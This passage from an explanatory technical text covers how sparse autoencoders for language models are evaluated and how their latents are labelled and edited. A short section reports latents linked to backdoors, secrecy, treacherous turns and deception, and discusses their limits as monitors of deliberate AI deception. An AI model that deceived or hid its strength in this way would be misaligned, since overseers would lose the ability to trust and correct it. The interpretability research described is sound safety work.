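Because the error is squared, small uniform errors lower the explained variance only slightly. In the two-dimensional example, the L1 penalty left a vector of length 2 about 10% too short, giving a squared error of 0.04. If the mean is zero and every activation has length 2, the variance is 4, so the explained variance is still 99%. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that reconstructions from the first Gemma Scope were also about 10% shorter than the originals.

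Explained variance means little without L0. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 entries, and any 2,304 independent directions, even randomly chosen ones, can reproduce every activation exactly. Good reconstruction is therefore meaningful only if the dictionary uses far fewer directions for each activation. To compare designs, researchers train several dictionaries of the same width at different sparsity levels and plot the error against L0. One design beats another if its error is lower at the same L0, preferably along the whole curve.

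The widths should match too, because the choice of latents carries information. Specifying one latent out of 16,384 takes 14 bits, and one out of 16.8 million takes 24. With 64 active latents, the wider dictionary can pass on about 640 more bits per token at the same L0.

### How one direction can inflate the score

Explained variance gives most weight to the directions along which activations vary most. This causes trouble in models with massive activations. If *w* is the share of variance along the dominant direction, then, as Delisle and Tan show,

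total unexplained = *w* × (unexplained along that direction) + (1 − *w*) × (unexplained elsewhere).

SAEs rebuild the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, 1 − *w* is about 1/890. Delisle and Tan's SAEs missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, but that is only 0.33 ÷ 890, or about 0.04%, of the total variance. The explained variance was therefore 99.96%. For GPT-2 it was 99.6%, even though the SAEs missed about 14% of the variance outside that direction.

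Some released dictionaries have the same problem. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance is about 2.1 times as large outside the dominant direction as it is overall, so an overall explained variance of 80% would correspond to about 58% outside that direction.

The results also depend on the test passages, because SAEs reconstruct the early tokens of a passage more easily. Engels and colleagues dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage for this reason. The student's passages are at most 128 tokens long, so they consist entirely of these easier early tokens.

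### Putting the rebuilt activation back

Activations can vary a lot along a direction with little effect on what the model does. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary SAE that devoted 593 latents to the area around one high-variance direction. At tokens after the first, replacing the activation's values along that direction with values from other text barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's predictions and later activations used two latents for the same area.

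The splice test directly measures how reconstruction errors affect the model's predictions. Researchers run text through the model up to the chosen layer, replace each activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. For one token, this loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers report the average over many tokens.

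Suppose the loss is 3.0 with the true activations and 3.2 with the rebuilt ones. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 5.0% for the correct token (a geometric mean), and 3.2 corresponds to 4.1%. To put the rise of 0.2 on a scale, researchers often also measure the loss with the activations set to zero. Say that this is 10.0. By the usual formula, which *Aligned Training* (2026) sets out,

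loss recovered = (10.0 − 3.2) ÷ (10.0 − 3.0) = 6.8 ÷ 7.0 ≈ 97%.

This makes the dictionary look better than it is, because zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers have computed. A loss of 10.0 is close to the 10.8 a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens. A dictionary with a spliced loss of 4.0, which cuts the typical probability from 5.0% to 1.8%, would still recover 86%.

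Replacing the activation with its mean is often a milder baseline. If that gave a loss of 5.0, the first dictionary would recover 90% and the poor one 50%. Researchers use both baselines, and Shi and colleagues warn that scores from the two are not comparable.

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so a rebuilt activation could shift probability among the other tokens without changing the loss. Some researchers therefore also report the KL divergence, which compares the model's full set of predicted probabilities with the original activation to those with the rebuilt one.

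The same change can affect explained variance and the splice test differently. He and colleagues found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 on Qwen3-1.7B had little effect on explained variance but generally improved the splice result. Delisle and Tan's bypass, which handles the dominant direction separately, reduced the rise in loss by up to 44% at the same sparsity. The reduction was largest where that direction dominated most, even though explained variance there was already near 100%.

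### Converting a loss into a training budget

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding scale: how much training compute would produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one? Within a family of similar models, loss falls fairly predictably as compute rises, so a developer can read the curve backwards. Suppose loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts it by 11%. A loss of 3.2 instead of 3.0 then corresponds to

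(3.2 ÷ 3.0)^(−1/0.05) = 1.067^(−20) ≈ 0.275

of the original compute. On this scale, a dictionary that recovers 97% of the loss costs the model nearly three-quarters of its training budget. The answer depends heavily on the curve. With a power of −0.1, the same rise in loss corresponds to 52% of the compute, so a conversion worked out for one model family can't be applied to another.

OpenAI knew how loss varied with training compute for GPT-4, so it could express the damage from imperfect reconstruction as an equivalent loss of compute. When a 16-million-latent dictionary's reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros. The compute figure is a better measure of how much the replacement harms the model, but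 it still reflects only average loss. GPT-4 with rebuilt activations may fail at different things than a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

### Published scores, 2023 to 2026

Two 2026 papers add figures for open models. *Size Doesn't Matter* covers dictionaries for Qwen3-8B, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* covers Gemma 2 2B dictionaries trained on different amounts of text. The table gives loss recovered relative to the zero baseline.

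| Source | Model | Latents | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer | 4,096 | 79% of loss recovered |
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer transformer | 131,072 | 94.5% of loss recovered |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | at least 65% of variance explained |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | 16 million | 98.2% of loss recovered |
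| *Size Doesn't Matter* | Qwen3-8B | 65,536 | 99.1% to 99.3% of loss recovered |
| *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* | Gemma 2 2B | 16,000 | 99.7% of loss recovered |
| Delisle and Tan | Qwen-2.5-7B | 14,336 | 99.96% of variance explained, but 67% outside the dominant direction |

The scores in the table are not directly comparable, although they seem to show steady progress. Bricken and colleagues zeroed only the MLP block, which leaves the token itself and the attention output in the residual stream. This does much less damage than zeroing the whole stream, so a given percentage is harder to reach. They advised considerable caution with the figures. They also expected a long tail of features, so that each further improvement in loss would take more latents than the last.

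The 99.7% for Gemma 2 2B is less impressive than it looks. That dictionary had about 1,900 latents active on an average token, close to the 2,304 entries in the activation. Training on 100 times as many tokens also barely raised the score, from 99.5% at 5 million tokens to 99.7% at 500 million.

Results at one layer may not hold at another. In Qwen3-1.7B, He and colleagues' residual-stream dictionaries preserved most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did markedly worse in the next three, and improved gradually in later layers. Dictionaries for attention outputs generally did worse in the splice test than those for the residual stream or the MLP outputs.

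### What is left over

The leftover error is the vector *x* − *x̂*. If it were pure noise, the activation would not help predict it. Engels and colleagues tested this on dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations, used 150,000 to fit the best linear map from the activation to the error, and tested the map on the rest. Depending on the dictionary, the map predicted 15% to 72% of the variation in the error. A second linear fit predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

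Missing features would produce this kind of pattern. If the dictionary has nothing that covers a direction *v* of length 1, the error contains the whole part of the activation *x* along *v*, which is (*x*·*v*)*v*, a linear function of *x*. Shrinkage would also make the error predictable, but the predicted error would be nearly parallel to the activation, with a cosine close to 1. Engels and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5.

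They summarize their result by saying that about half of the error vector is linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that the score behind this figure averages a separate result for each entry of the vector, so it is not exactly a share of the total error.

Wider dictionaries leave less error, but at the middle layers of both Gemma models the reduction came almost entirely from the predictable part. At a fixed L0, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the fitted curve for the unexplained share is

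0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317).

By this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained and one with a million leaves 22%. No dictionary, however wide, would leave less than 18.6% unexplained. Gao and colleagues' fit for GPT-4 has a similar lower limit, about 20% with 32 active latents and 18% with 128.

These floors are constants in curves fitted to the widths that researchers have tried, and nobody has observed them. At some other layers, the unpredictable part did shrink somewhat as the dictionary grew. If a floor exists, it may come from unstructured noise in the activations, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. Gao and colleagues' exponents imply that doubling the width cuts the error by only about 3% on random Gaussian data, compared with 16% on GPT-2's activations. The floor could also come from structure that doesn't break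 down into a few straight directions, such as a curved feature or one spread over many dimensions.

A weak encoder does not seem to be the main cause of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary and the number of active latents fixed but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination. The unexplained variance fell by 3% to 5%, and the unpredictable part of the error hardly changed.

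They also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the predictable part left 54% of it unexplained. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% unexplained, and its latents were somewhat less interpretable. This is weak support for the idea that only the predictable part consists of features the dictionary has not yet learned, because neither SAE reconstructed its part well.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives better support for at least the first half of that idea. Its dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on clinical text, had a smaller reconstruction error than Gemma Scope's, and the error was less linearly predictable. A dictionary that uses all its latents for one subject apparently learns features that a general one lacks the capacity to include.

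### Whether the error is worse than noise

An SAE's error could be small and still lie in the directions the model is most sensitive to. Engels and colleagues report that Wes Gurnee found signs of this in 2024. Replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions raised the loss more than adding random vectors of the same length as the error, and Gurnee called the errors pathological.

Two follow-ups, by Stefan Heimersheim with Jake Mendel and by Daniel Lee with Heimersheim, compared SAE errors with changes of the same size along the difference between two randomly chosen real activations. The SAE errors did no more damage than these changes, although they do more than random noise. Random noise does less damage probably because a random vector in a thousand or more dimensions points mostly in directions along which real activations hardly vary, so the later layers are less sensitive to it.

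Engels and colleagues also added each part of the error back to the reconstruction. Adding either part lowered the loss roughly in proportion to its size, so the unpredictable part contains information the model uses. Researchers who edit a single latent therefore often keep the whole error in place, so that the edit is the only change.

### What a good score supports

A good splice score means that, at this layer and on text like the test text, the reconstruction on average keeps most of what the later layers use to predict the next token. This average can hide serious failures. The rise of 0.2 in the example could come from every token becoming slightly harder to predict, or from the loss rising by 10 on 2% of tokens and staying the same on the rest.

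A small part of an activation can also strongly affect a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues isolated one component of the vectors a model uses for various concepts. They built this component from directions that affect the probability of particular words, and it held only 6% to 7% of each vector's variance. When the model had to give an example from a category, swapping this component for another concept's put that concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest of the vector did so in 5%. A dictionary could therefore in principle explain 93% of the variance and miss the component, but the experiment did not test whether SAEs do this, and nobody appears to have repeated it.

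A good score is also weak evidence that the latents match features. On artificial data, dictionaries have explained about two-thirds of the variance while recovering almost none of the true directions. Similar gaps appear in real models. *Size Doesn't Matter* compares a standard SAE for Qwen3-8B with variants whose encoders score latents by cosine similarity. They reconstructed activations about equally well, but a classifier limited to one latent detected concepts with 67% accuracy using the standard SAE and 81% using the variants.

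In the simplest case, reconstruction cannot reveal absorption, because the decoder returns the same vector for "of" whether or not the preposition latent is active. Shi and colleagues report that Matryoshka training reduced absorption in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05 on a first-letter test, but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. A researcher who chose between the dictionaries by explained variance would have picked the one with far more absorption. Loss recovered can also fail to reveal the problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, the absorption rate of the Gemma dictionaries roughly doubled, from 10% to 21%, as training data grew from 5 million to 500 million tokens, while loss recovered rose by 0.2 points.

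The leftover error matters most when a search through the active latents finds none that concern a topic. The model may still represent the topic in the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to rebuild, and in normal use the later layers receive that part too.

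## Describing what a latent responds to

A newly trained dictionary has no labels. Each latent has an index number, a direction and an encoder row. A researcher looking for a latent about tax law, for example, has to work out from examples what each one responds to.

### Collecting examples

Researchers usually run a large body of text through the model and the SAE to see where the latent is active, select some of those passages, write a short description of what they have in common, and then test the description on passages that weren't used to write it. Delisle and Tan used separate sets of articles for writing and testing, each about 500,000 tokens long. They based each description on up to ten of the latent's strongest examples, plus five from each quarter of its nonzero activations.

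The weaker examples matter because the strongest ones can mislead. If a latent is active on 10,000 tokens, the twenty strongest are only 0.2% of them, and the latent may respond to other things in the rest. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have a single meaning in their top examples but have several at lower activations.

They therefore divided each latent's range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly across them. One of the team, Adam Jermyn, scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were latents and which were neurons. The team considered anything that scored above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that Jermyn could not even form a hypothesis. The descriptions fitted the latents' higher intervals better than their lower ones.

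A handful of examples can also fit several descriptions. *SAEExplainer* (2026) discusses a latent whose published label is "third-person singular verbs" but which is active on the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits the examples because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but new texts written to match the label did not activate the latent.

### Letting language models write and test the labels

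Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2. One language model reads the examples and writes a description. A second model, or a fresh session of the first, receives only the description and predicts where the latent will be active in new text.

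Bricken and colleagues used Claude for both jobs. For each latent, Claude predicted the activation on every token of 60 nine-token excerpts, 540 predictions in all. The score was the Spearman correlation between predicted and true activations, which compares only their order. If four tokens have true activations of 1, 2, 5 and 9 and the predictions are 0, 3, 2 and 8, the middle two are in the wrong order and the score is 0.8. A perfect ordering scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0. Because a sparse latent is inactive in almost all random text, the team took half the excerpts from across the 11 intervals and weighted the results to correct for this sampling.

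This method, simulation, is expensive because the model has to predict a number for every token. In detection, the judge model only predicts whether the latent is active somewhere in a passage. In fuzzing, the judge is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that fuzzing agreed best with human scores, with a correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Detection cost about $588 per 100,000 latents with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge. At that price, scoring the roughly 12 million live latents in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary would cost about $70,000.

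A score also has to penalise descriptions that are too broad, such as "text", which matches every passage whether or not the latent is active. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the harmonic mean of the share of active passages that match the description and the share of inactive passages that don't. "Text" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 50%.

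### Specificity and sensitivity

A latent is specific if it is active only when the concept is present, and sensitive if it is active whenever the concept is present. Medical statisticians define specificity differently, as the share of healthy people who test negative, and the difference matters when a concept is rare.

Suppose a latent is active on 90% of passages about some concept and on 1% of all others, and the concept occurs in 0.1% of passages. Of a million passages, 1,000 are about the concept, and the latent is active on 900 of them. It is also active on 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only about 8% of the passages that activate the latent (900 of 10,890) are therefore about the concept, even though the latent's specificity is 99%. To raise that share to 90%, the latent would have to be active on only about 0.01% of the other passages.

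A researcher who tested this latent on 500 passages about the concept and 500 others would expect 450 correct activations and 5 false ones, so about 99% of the activations would be correct. Using equal numbers of positive and negative examples is convenient, but it hides how much larger the share of false activations would be in text where the concept is rare.

Detection tests avoid this error because they sample passages by whether the latent is active, not by whether the concept is present. But they hardly measure sensitivity. If a latent is inactive on half the passages about a concept that occurs in 0.1% of text, only about one inactive passage in 2,000 contains the concept. A test with 50 random inactive passages, the number Delisle and Tan used, has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one such passage.

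*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measured sensitivity directly. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent. They gave it no description of the latent, so a bad label couldn't affect the result. They applied this method to a dictionary of a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

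Poor imitation can't explain most of the cases where a new text failed to activate the latent. Human judges, who did not know where each text came from, rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate it. The figure of 82 in 1,347, about 6%, is probably too low for the dictionary as a whole. Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that needed more context than a short excerpt provides, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 they sampled. Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, as one would expect if narrow latents absorb cases that a general one should cover.

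### The Arabic-script latent

The Arabic latent from 2023 is a favourable case, because a program can recognise Arabic script without a language model's judgement. Bricken and colleagues gave each token a score, the logarithm of

(probability of the token in Arabic script) ÷ (probability of the token in the training text as a whole).

The earlier figure, that 81% of the tokens activating the latent are Arabic, comes from this score. Since only 0.13% of all tokens are Arabic, the latent must be active about 3,300 times as often on Arabic tokens as on others, compared with a ratio of only 90 in the example above.

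Sensitivity was weaker. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the latent's activity and a yes-or-no version of the Arabic score was 0.74. False activations and misses both lower this figure. Besides missing the prefix "al-", the latent is usually active only on the second token of the many Arabic letters that the model's tokenizer splits in two. Another latent covers the first token. "Arabic script" is a good short label, but a full description would have to mention these gaps.

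The team also multiplied the latent's direction by the model's later weights to estimate how much the latent raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The tokens whose scores it raised most formed a separate cluster of Arabic characters and fragments of them. The autoencoder had no access to those later weights during training, so this result is independent evidence for the label.

A latent and a test sometimes disagree because the test is inaccurate. The team's base64 latent had a correlation of only 0.38 with a program that recognised base64 strings, but the program also accepted hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. A latent for DNA sequences was active on triplets separated by spaces, which the DNA program rejected. Most latents have no such program, and the team acknowledged picking these cases because they were easy to check.

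### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

No range of characters identifies text about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the bridge in the 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and they used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to check it. Opus read roughly 1,000 passages on which the latent was active and rated how well each fitted the description:

| Rating | Meaning |
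| --- | --- |
| 0 | the description is irrelevant to the passage |
| 1 | related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near the active token |
| 2 | loosely related to the active token, or related to the text near it |
| 3 | the description cleanly identifies the active text |

The passages with strong activations fitted the description well. Those with weaker activations mentioned other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, and monuments elsewhere. The latent might respond weakly to related ideas, activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, or the dictionary might have learned a slightly wrong direction. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations.

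The ratings also cover only passages where the latent was active, so they measure only specificity. The team said it had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity, because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias. As a basic check, they took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. This latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary on every sentence. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained no images. These checks show that the latent doesn't merely match the English name, but the opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is a very easy test.

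A label has to be precise enough to distinguish a latent from its neighbours. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active latents were the Golden Gate Bridge latent, one for the word "bridge" in various languages, one for phrases containing "Golden Gate", one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one for famous landmarks. A passage about the bridge is consistent with all five labels. The team also tested the effect of the Golden Gate Bridge latent by clamping it to a high value, which made Claude identify itself as the bridge.

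### Latents that seem relevant to safety

Templeton and colleagues also searched for latents related to ways an AI system could cause harm. One responded to errors in code, and the team worked out which errors by looking for counterexamples to each description they tried. The latent was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in a Python program. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It was inactive when "rihgt" appeared in an English sentence, so it did not detect misspellings in general. It was also active on division by zero, which showed that it responded to more than misspellings in code. The team described it as responding to a broad range of code errors, and suspected that other latents cover further kinds.

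Other latents concerned security vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors, flattery, secrecy, scam emails, biological weapons, and hiding one's strength while biding one's time. The backdoor latent was active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. For most of these latents, the team published only a few of the strongest examples and some steering experiments, less evidence than it collected for the bridge latent.

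The latents' names sound more alarming than the examples. The passages that most strongly activate the "treacherous turns" latent include one about a company that breaks its promises after an acquisition and one about a website that adds advertising once it dominates its market. A model trained on many stories about betrayal should have some representation of betrayal. The team made this point too, writing that these latents should surprise nobody and should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They distinguished between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. They also said they had not shown that any of the latents was useful for safety.

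They were equally careful about what Claude's latents indicate when someone asks it about itself. Questions like "How do you feel?" activated latents for ghosts and souls, for insincere answers like "I'm fine", and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. This may be harmless, since a model might use a latent about dangerous AI to explain that its developers trained it not to be dangerous. The team thought it more important to learn when such latents are active. Anyone using one as an alarm would need to know its rates of misses and false activations, and the base-rate problem would be severe for a behaviour as rare as deliberate deception.

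### Labels that fit too many latents

A description can be accurate and still fail to identify a latent. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the latents shared a label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" covered 101 latents. Identifying one latent among 722 takes 9.5 bits of information, and a label supplied 6.65 on average. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven latents.

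The 82% figure probably overstates the problem for an ordinary dictionary. The most common labels in this collection nearly all concern grammatical number or gender, so many of its latents would be similar anyway. The 101 latents for plural nouns also come from two models and 18 layers, and a researcher who knows the layer can rule most of them out. Still, the experts sometimes noted differences that the label omits, such as that a latent is active mainly in algebra or in scientific writing.

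Ordinary detection cannot reveal this problem. Two latents that are active on the same passages and have the same label must get the same score, and even latents that differ somewhat can both score well against random text. McCann proposes comparing each latent with its closest neighbours. The judge receives one passage that activates only the first latent and one that activates only the second, and rates how well each fits the first latent's description. If the description fits both latents equally well, the judge will favour the correct passage about half the time. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much work as one detection score. McCann has not yet run it on a real dictionary.

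Hard negatives, inactive passages chosen to resemble active ones, address the same weakness. Delisle and Tan take theirs from passages that activate a latent with a similar direction. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write texts that fall just outside the description. For a latent described as responding to cats, such a text might be about dogs. A description passes if the latent is active on at least 80% of the texts that fit it and inactive on at least 80% of those that nearly do. An AI agent revises failed descriptions for up to ten rounds, which raised the average score on 100 Gemma latents from 82% to 91%. Some of that gain may come from fitting the test, since the agent revises descriptions using the same score that measures the result.

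Hard negatives matter most for abstract labels. Wang and colleagues discuss latents that are active on "wait" when a model reconsiders its reasoning, but also in "Please wait by the entrance". A latent for reconsidering should be inactive on that sentence and active on a change of plan that doesn't contain the word. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a test for both requirements. A language model writes non-reasoning texts that might still activate the latent, and paraphrases reasoning that does activate it, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary and syntax.

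Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the right test depends on the claim, because a latent for a particular word need not stay active when the text is paraphrased. Many latents seem to be of this kind. When Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 latents from an ordinary SAE for Qwen3.5-9B, only 17% had a consistent meaning that a fixed phrase or punctuation pattern could not explain. Training on averages over longer stretches of text raised the share to 35%.

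### Describing a latent by its effect on the output

Most of the descriptions so far are based on the text that activates a latent. When researchers looked at a latent's effect on the output, as with the Arabic, Golden Gate Bridge and safety-related latents, they were checking a description they already had. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe latents by the words they promote. One of their methods multiplies the latent's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final vectors into token scores, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. The other, which takes more compute, amplifies the latent on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model turns the list into a description.

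To test how well a description captured a latent's effect on the output, they generated three sets of text, one with that latent amplified and two with other latents amplified. A judge then picked the set that best matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions based on activating text and 55% to 57% of the time with the two output-based kinds. The output-based descriptions were worse at predicting what activates a latent. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best on both tests, scoring about 66% on the output test.

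The text that activates a latent can differ a great deal from the words the latent promotes. For example, one latent is active on text about competition in business and promotes words related to war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Among 100 latents compared, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, the two descriptions complemented each other or the output description was more general.

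Liu and colleagues found an even larger gap. Of 215 latents for which both descriptions passed their tests, 71% had descriptions with different meanings. Most of these pairs were related. One latent responds to tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Puglia, so "tourism" would be a reasonable label for most purposes. For about 7% of the 215, the evidence supported no connection between the two descriptions. One of these latents responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". A researcher who amplified it because of its input label would get British English instead of text about progress.

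## Editing a latent to test whether the model uses it

Two latents can fit the same description even though the model uses only one of them. In May 2026, Purvi Goel, Isaac Kauvar and Nicholas Turner at Anthropic reported such a pair, found by asking a language model for the colour of grass. Both latents respond to text about green, mostly in code, and promote words related to green. Both were active on the same token of the question. Inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other left the answer unchanged.

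A latent can track a concept without affecting the answer because an activation contains much more than the model uses for its next prediction. The model may have computed the concept for a later token or as a by-product of something else, and later layers respond only to the directions their weights pick out. An SAE's training does not distinguish latents that affect the answer from those that only track a concept. To find out whether a latent matters, researchers change its value while the model runs and observe the output.

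### Ablation, clamping and steering

Ablation sets a latent to zero, which removes its contribution to the activation. Clamping holds the latent at a chosen value, often several times higher than ordinary text produces. Steering is the general term for pushing activations in some direction to change what the model does, most simply by adding the same vector at every token. The vector can be a latent's direction, but it can also come from outside a dictionary, for example from editing a written explanation of an activation.

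Suppose a latent has the value 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Clamping it to 10 sets both values to 10, while adding 10 gives 13 and 10.

Ablation tests whether the output depends on the latent, and clamping tests whether the latent can produce a behaviour. If an ablation has no effect, the model may still use the latent, because other latents may carry the same information. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, is active alongside several related ones.

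The most active latents are often not the ones with the largest effects on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", ablated each active latent in turn, and measured how much this lowered the score of "Sacramento" relative to "Albany". The five latents with the largest effects concerned Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects.

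Templeton and colleagues then changed the prompt to ask for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers latents had the largest effects. The California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, as expected if the model had used them earlier to work out the state. They called the example somewhat cherry-picked. On some other prompts, the important latents mostly concerned the input or the output and revealed no interesting steps in between.

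Ablating every latent is slow because each one needs its own run of the model. Attribution is a faster estimate:

attribution = (value of the latent) × (slope of the score along the latent's direction).

If a latent has the value 4 and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit along its direction, its attribution is 2. The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same as the latent falls to zero. In Templeton and colleagues' case studies, attributions and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8, and eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions on the Sacramento prompt were also in the top ten by ablation effect.

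### Keeping the reconstruction error

After editing a latent, a researcher has to pass an activation back to the model. Write *h* for the original activation, *z* for its list of latents, *z′* for the edited list, *D* for the dictionary's directions and *b* for the decoder's bias. One option is to pass on the decoded vector *b* + *Dz′*. This makes two changes at once, because it also discards the reconstruction error *e* = *h* − (*b* + *Dz*). Adding the error back gives

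*h′* = *b* + *Dz′* + *e* = *h* + *D*(*z′* − *z*).

The edited activation now differs from the original only by the edit itself.

For example, suppose *h* = (2, 1, 0.5), the bias is zero, and the dictionary has two latents. The French latent has direction (1, 0, 0) and value 1.8, and the question latent has direction (0, 1, 0) and value 0.9. The reconstruction is (1.8, 0.9, 0), so the error is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). Suppose also that the model's score for the next word "le" is the first entry of the activation plus twice the third. The original activation then gives a score of 3, and the question latent has no effect on the score.

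| Edit | Activation passed on | Score for "le" | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | (2, 1, 0.5) | 3 | 0 |
| Reconstruction only, no latent changed | (1.8, 0.9, 0) | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Question latent ablated, error discarded | (1.8, 0, 0) | 1.8 | −1.2 |
| Question latent ablated, error kept | (2, 0.1, 0.5) | 3 | 0 |
| French latent ablated, error discarded | (0, 0.9, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| French latent ablated, error kept | (0.2, 1, 0.5) | 1.2 | −1.8 |

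Leaving out the error makes the question latent appear to matter and the French latent appear to matter more than it does. Subtracting 1.2 from both drops would fix this here only because the score is a weighted sum. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so the damage from a poor reconstruction can interact with the edit.

Keeping the error can make ablation incomplete. In the last row, 0.2 of the French direction remains because the dictionary had underestimated it. If the dictionary misses a large part of how the model represents French, that part remains after the latent is ablated, and the model's output may not change.

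### Controls

Lamsiyah and colleagues list several controls for these experiments, each of which addresses a different alternative explanation.

A null edit runs the whole procedure without changing any latent. If the researcher adds the reconstruction error back, the result must equal the original activation, so any change in the model's output points to a mistake in the code. If the researcher leaves the error out, the null edit measures how much the reconstruction alone degrades the model's output.

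A large enough push in almost any direction will disrupt the text, so researchers also try random vectors of the same length as the edit. Random vectors do comparatively little damage, so an edit could have a larger effect than a random vector even if that effect has little to do with the latent's label. Pushing the same distance along other latents' directions is a stricter comparison.

Researchers also need to check whether the edit affects unrelated behavior. Clamping a latent for legal language might produce legal vocabulary and also ruin the model's arithmetic. The arithmetic errors would weaken the claim that the edit is specific to legal language, even though the latent would still affect legal language.

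Editing a latent may produce an activation that no text would produce. Setting the latent to several values, including some it takes on real text, shows whether the effect appears within the latent's normal range or only far beyond it.

### Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent

In the best-known clamping experiment, Templeton and colleagues went far outside that range, holding the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times the highest value they had observed. Claude then identified itself as the bridge. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of the model with this latent turned up, called Golden Gate Claude.

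The experiment supports the label because the team wrote the label from texts that activate the latent, then clamped the latent on prompts where it was inactive. If the label were wrong, it probably wouldn't have matched the result. But no ordinary text raises the latent to ten times its maximum, so the experiment is better evidence of what this direction can make Claude do than of how Claude uses it when someone mentions the bridge.

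The tests on code are more informative about computation, because code has a correct output. When the team clamped the code-error latent to three times its maximum, Claude responded to a correct program with an invented error message. At minus five times its maximum, Claude ignored a real bug and gave the output that the program would have produced without the bug. With a slightly different prompt, it rewrote the code to remove the bug, though this depended on the exact wording. The encoder's ReLU prevents the latent from being negative in normal use, so the two results with negative values also come from artificial states.

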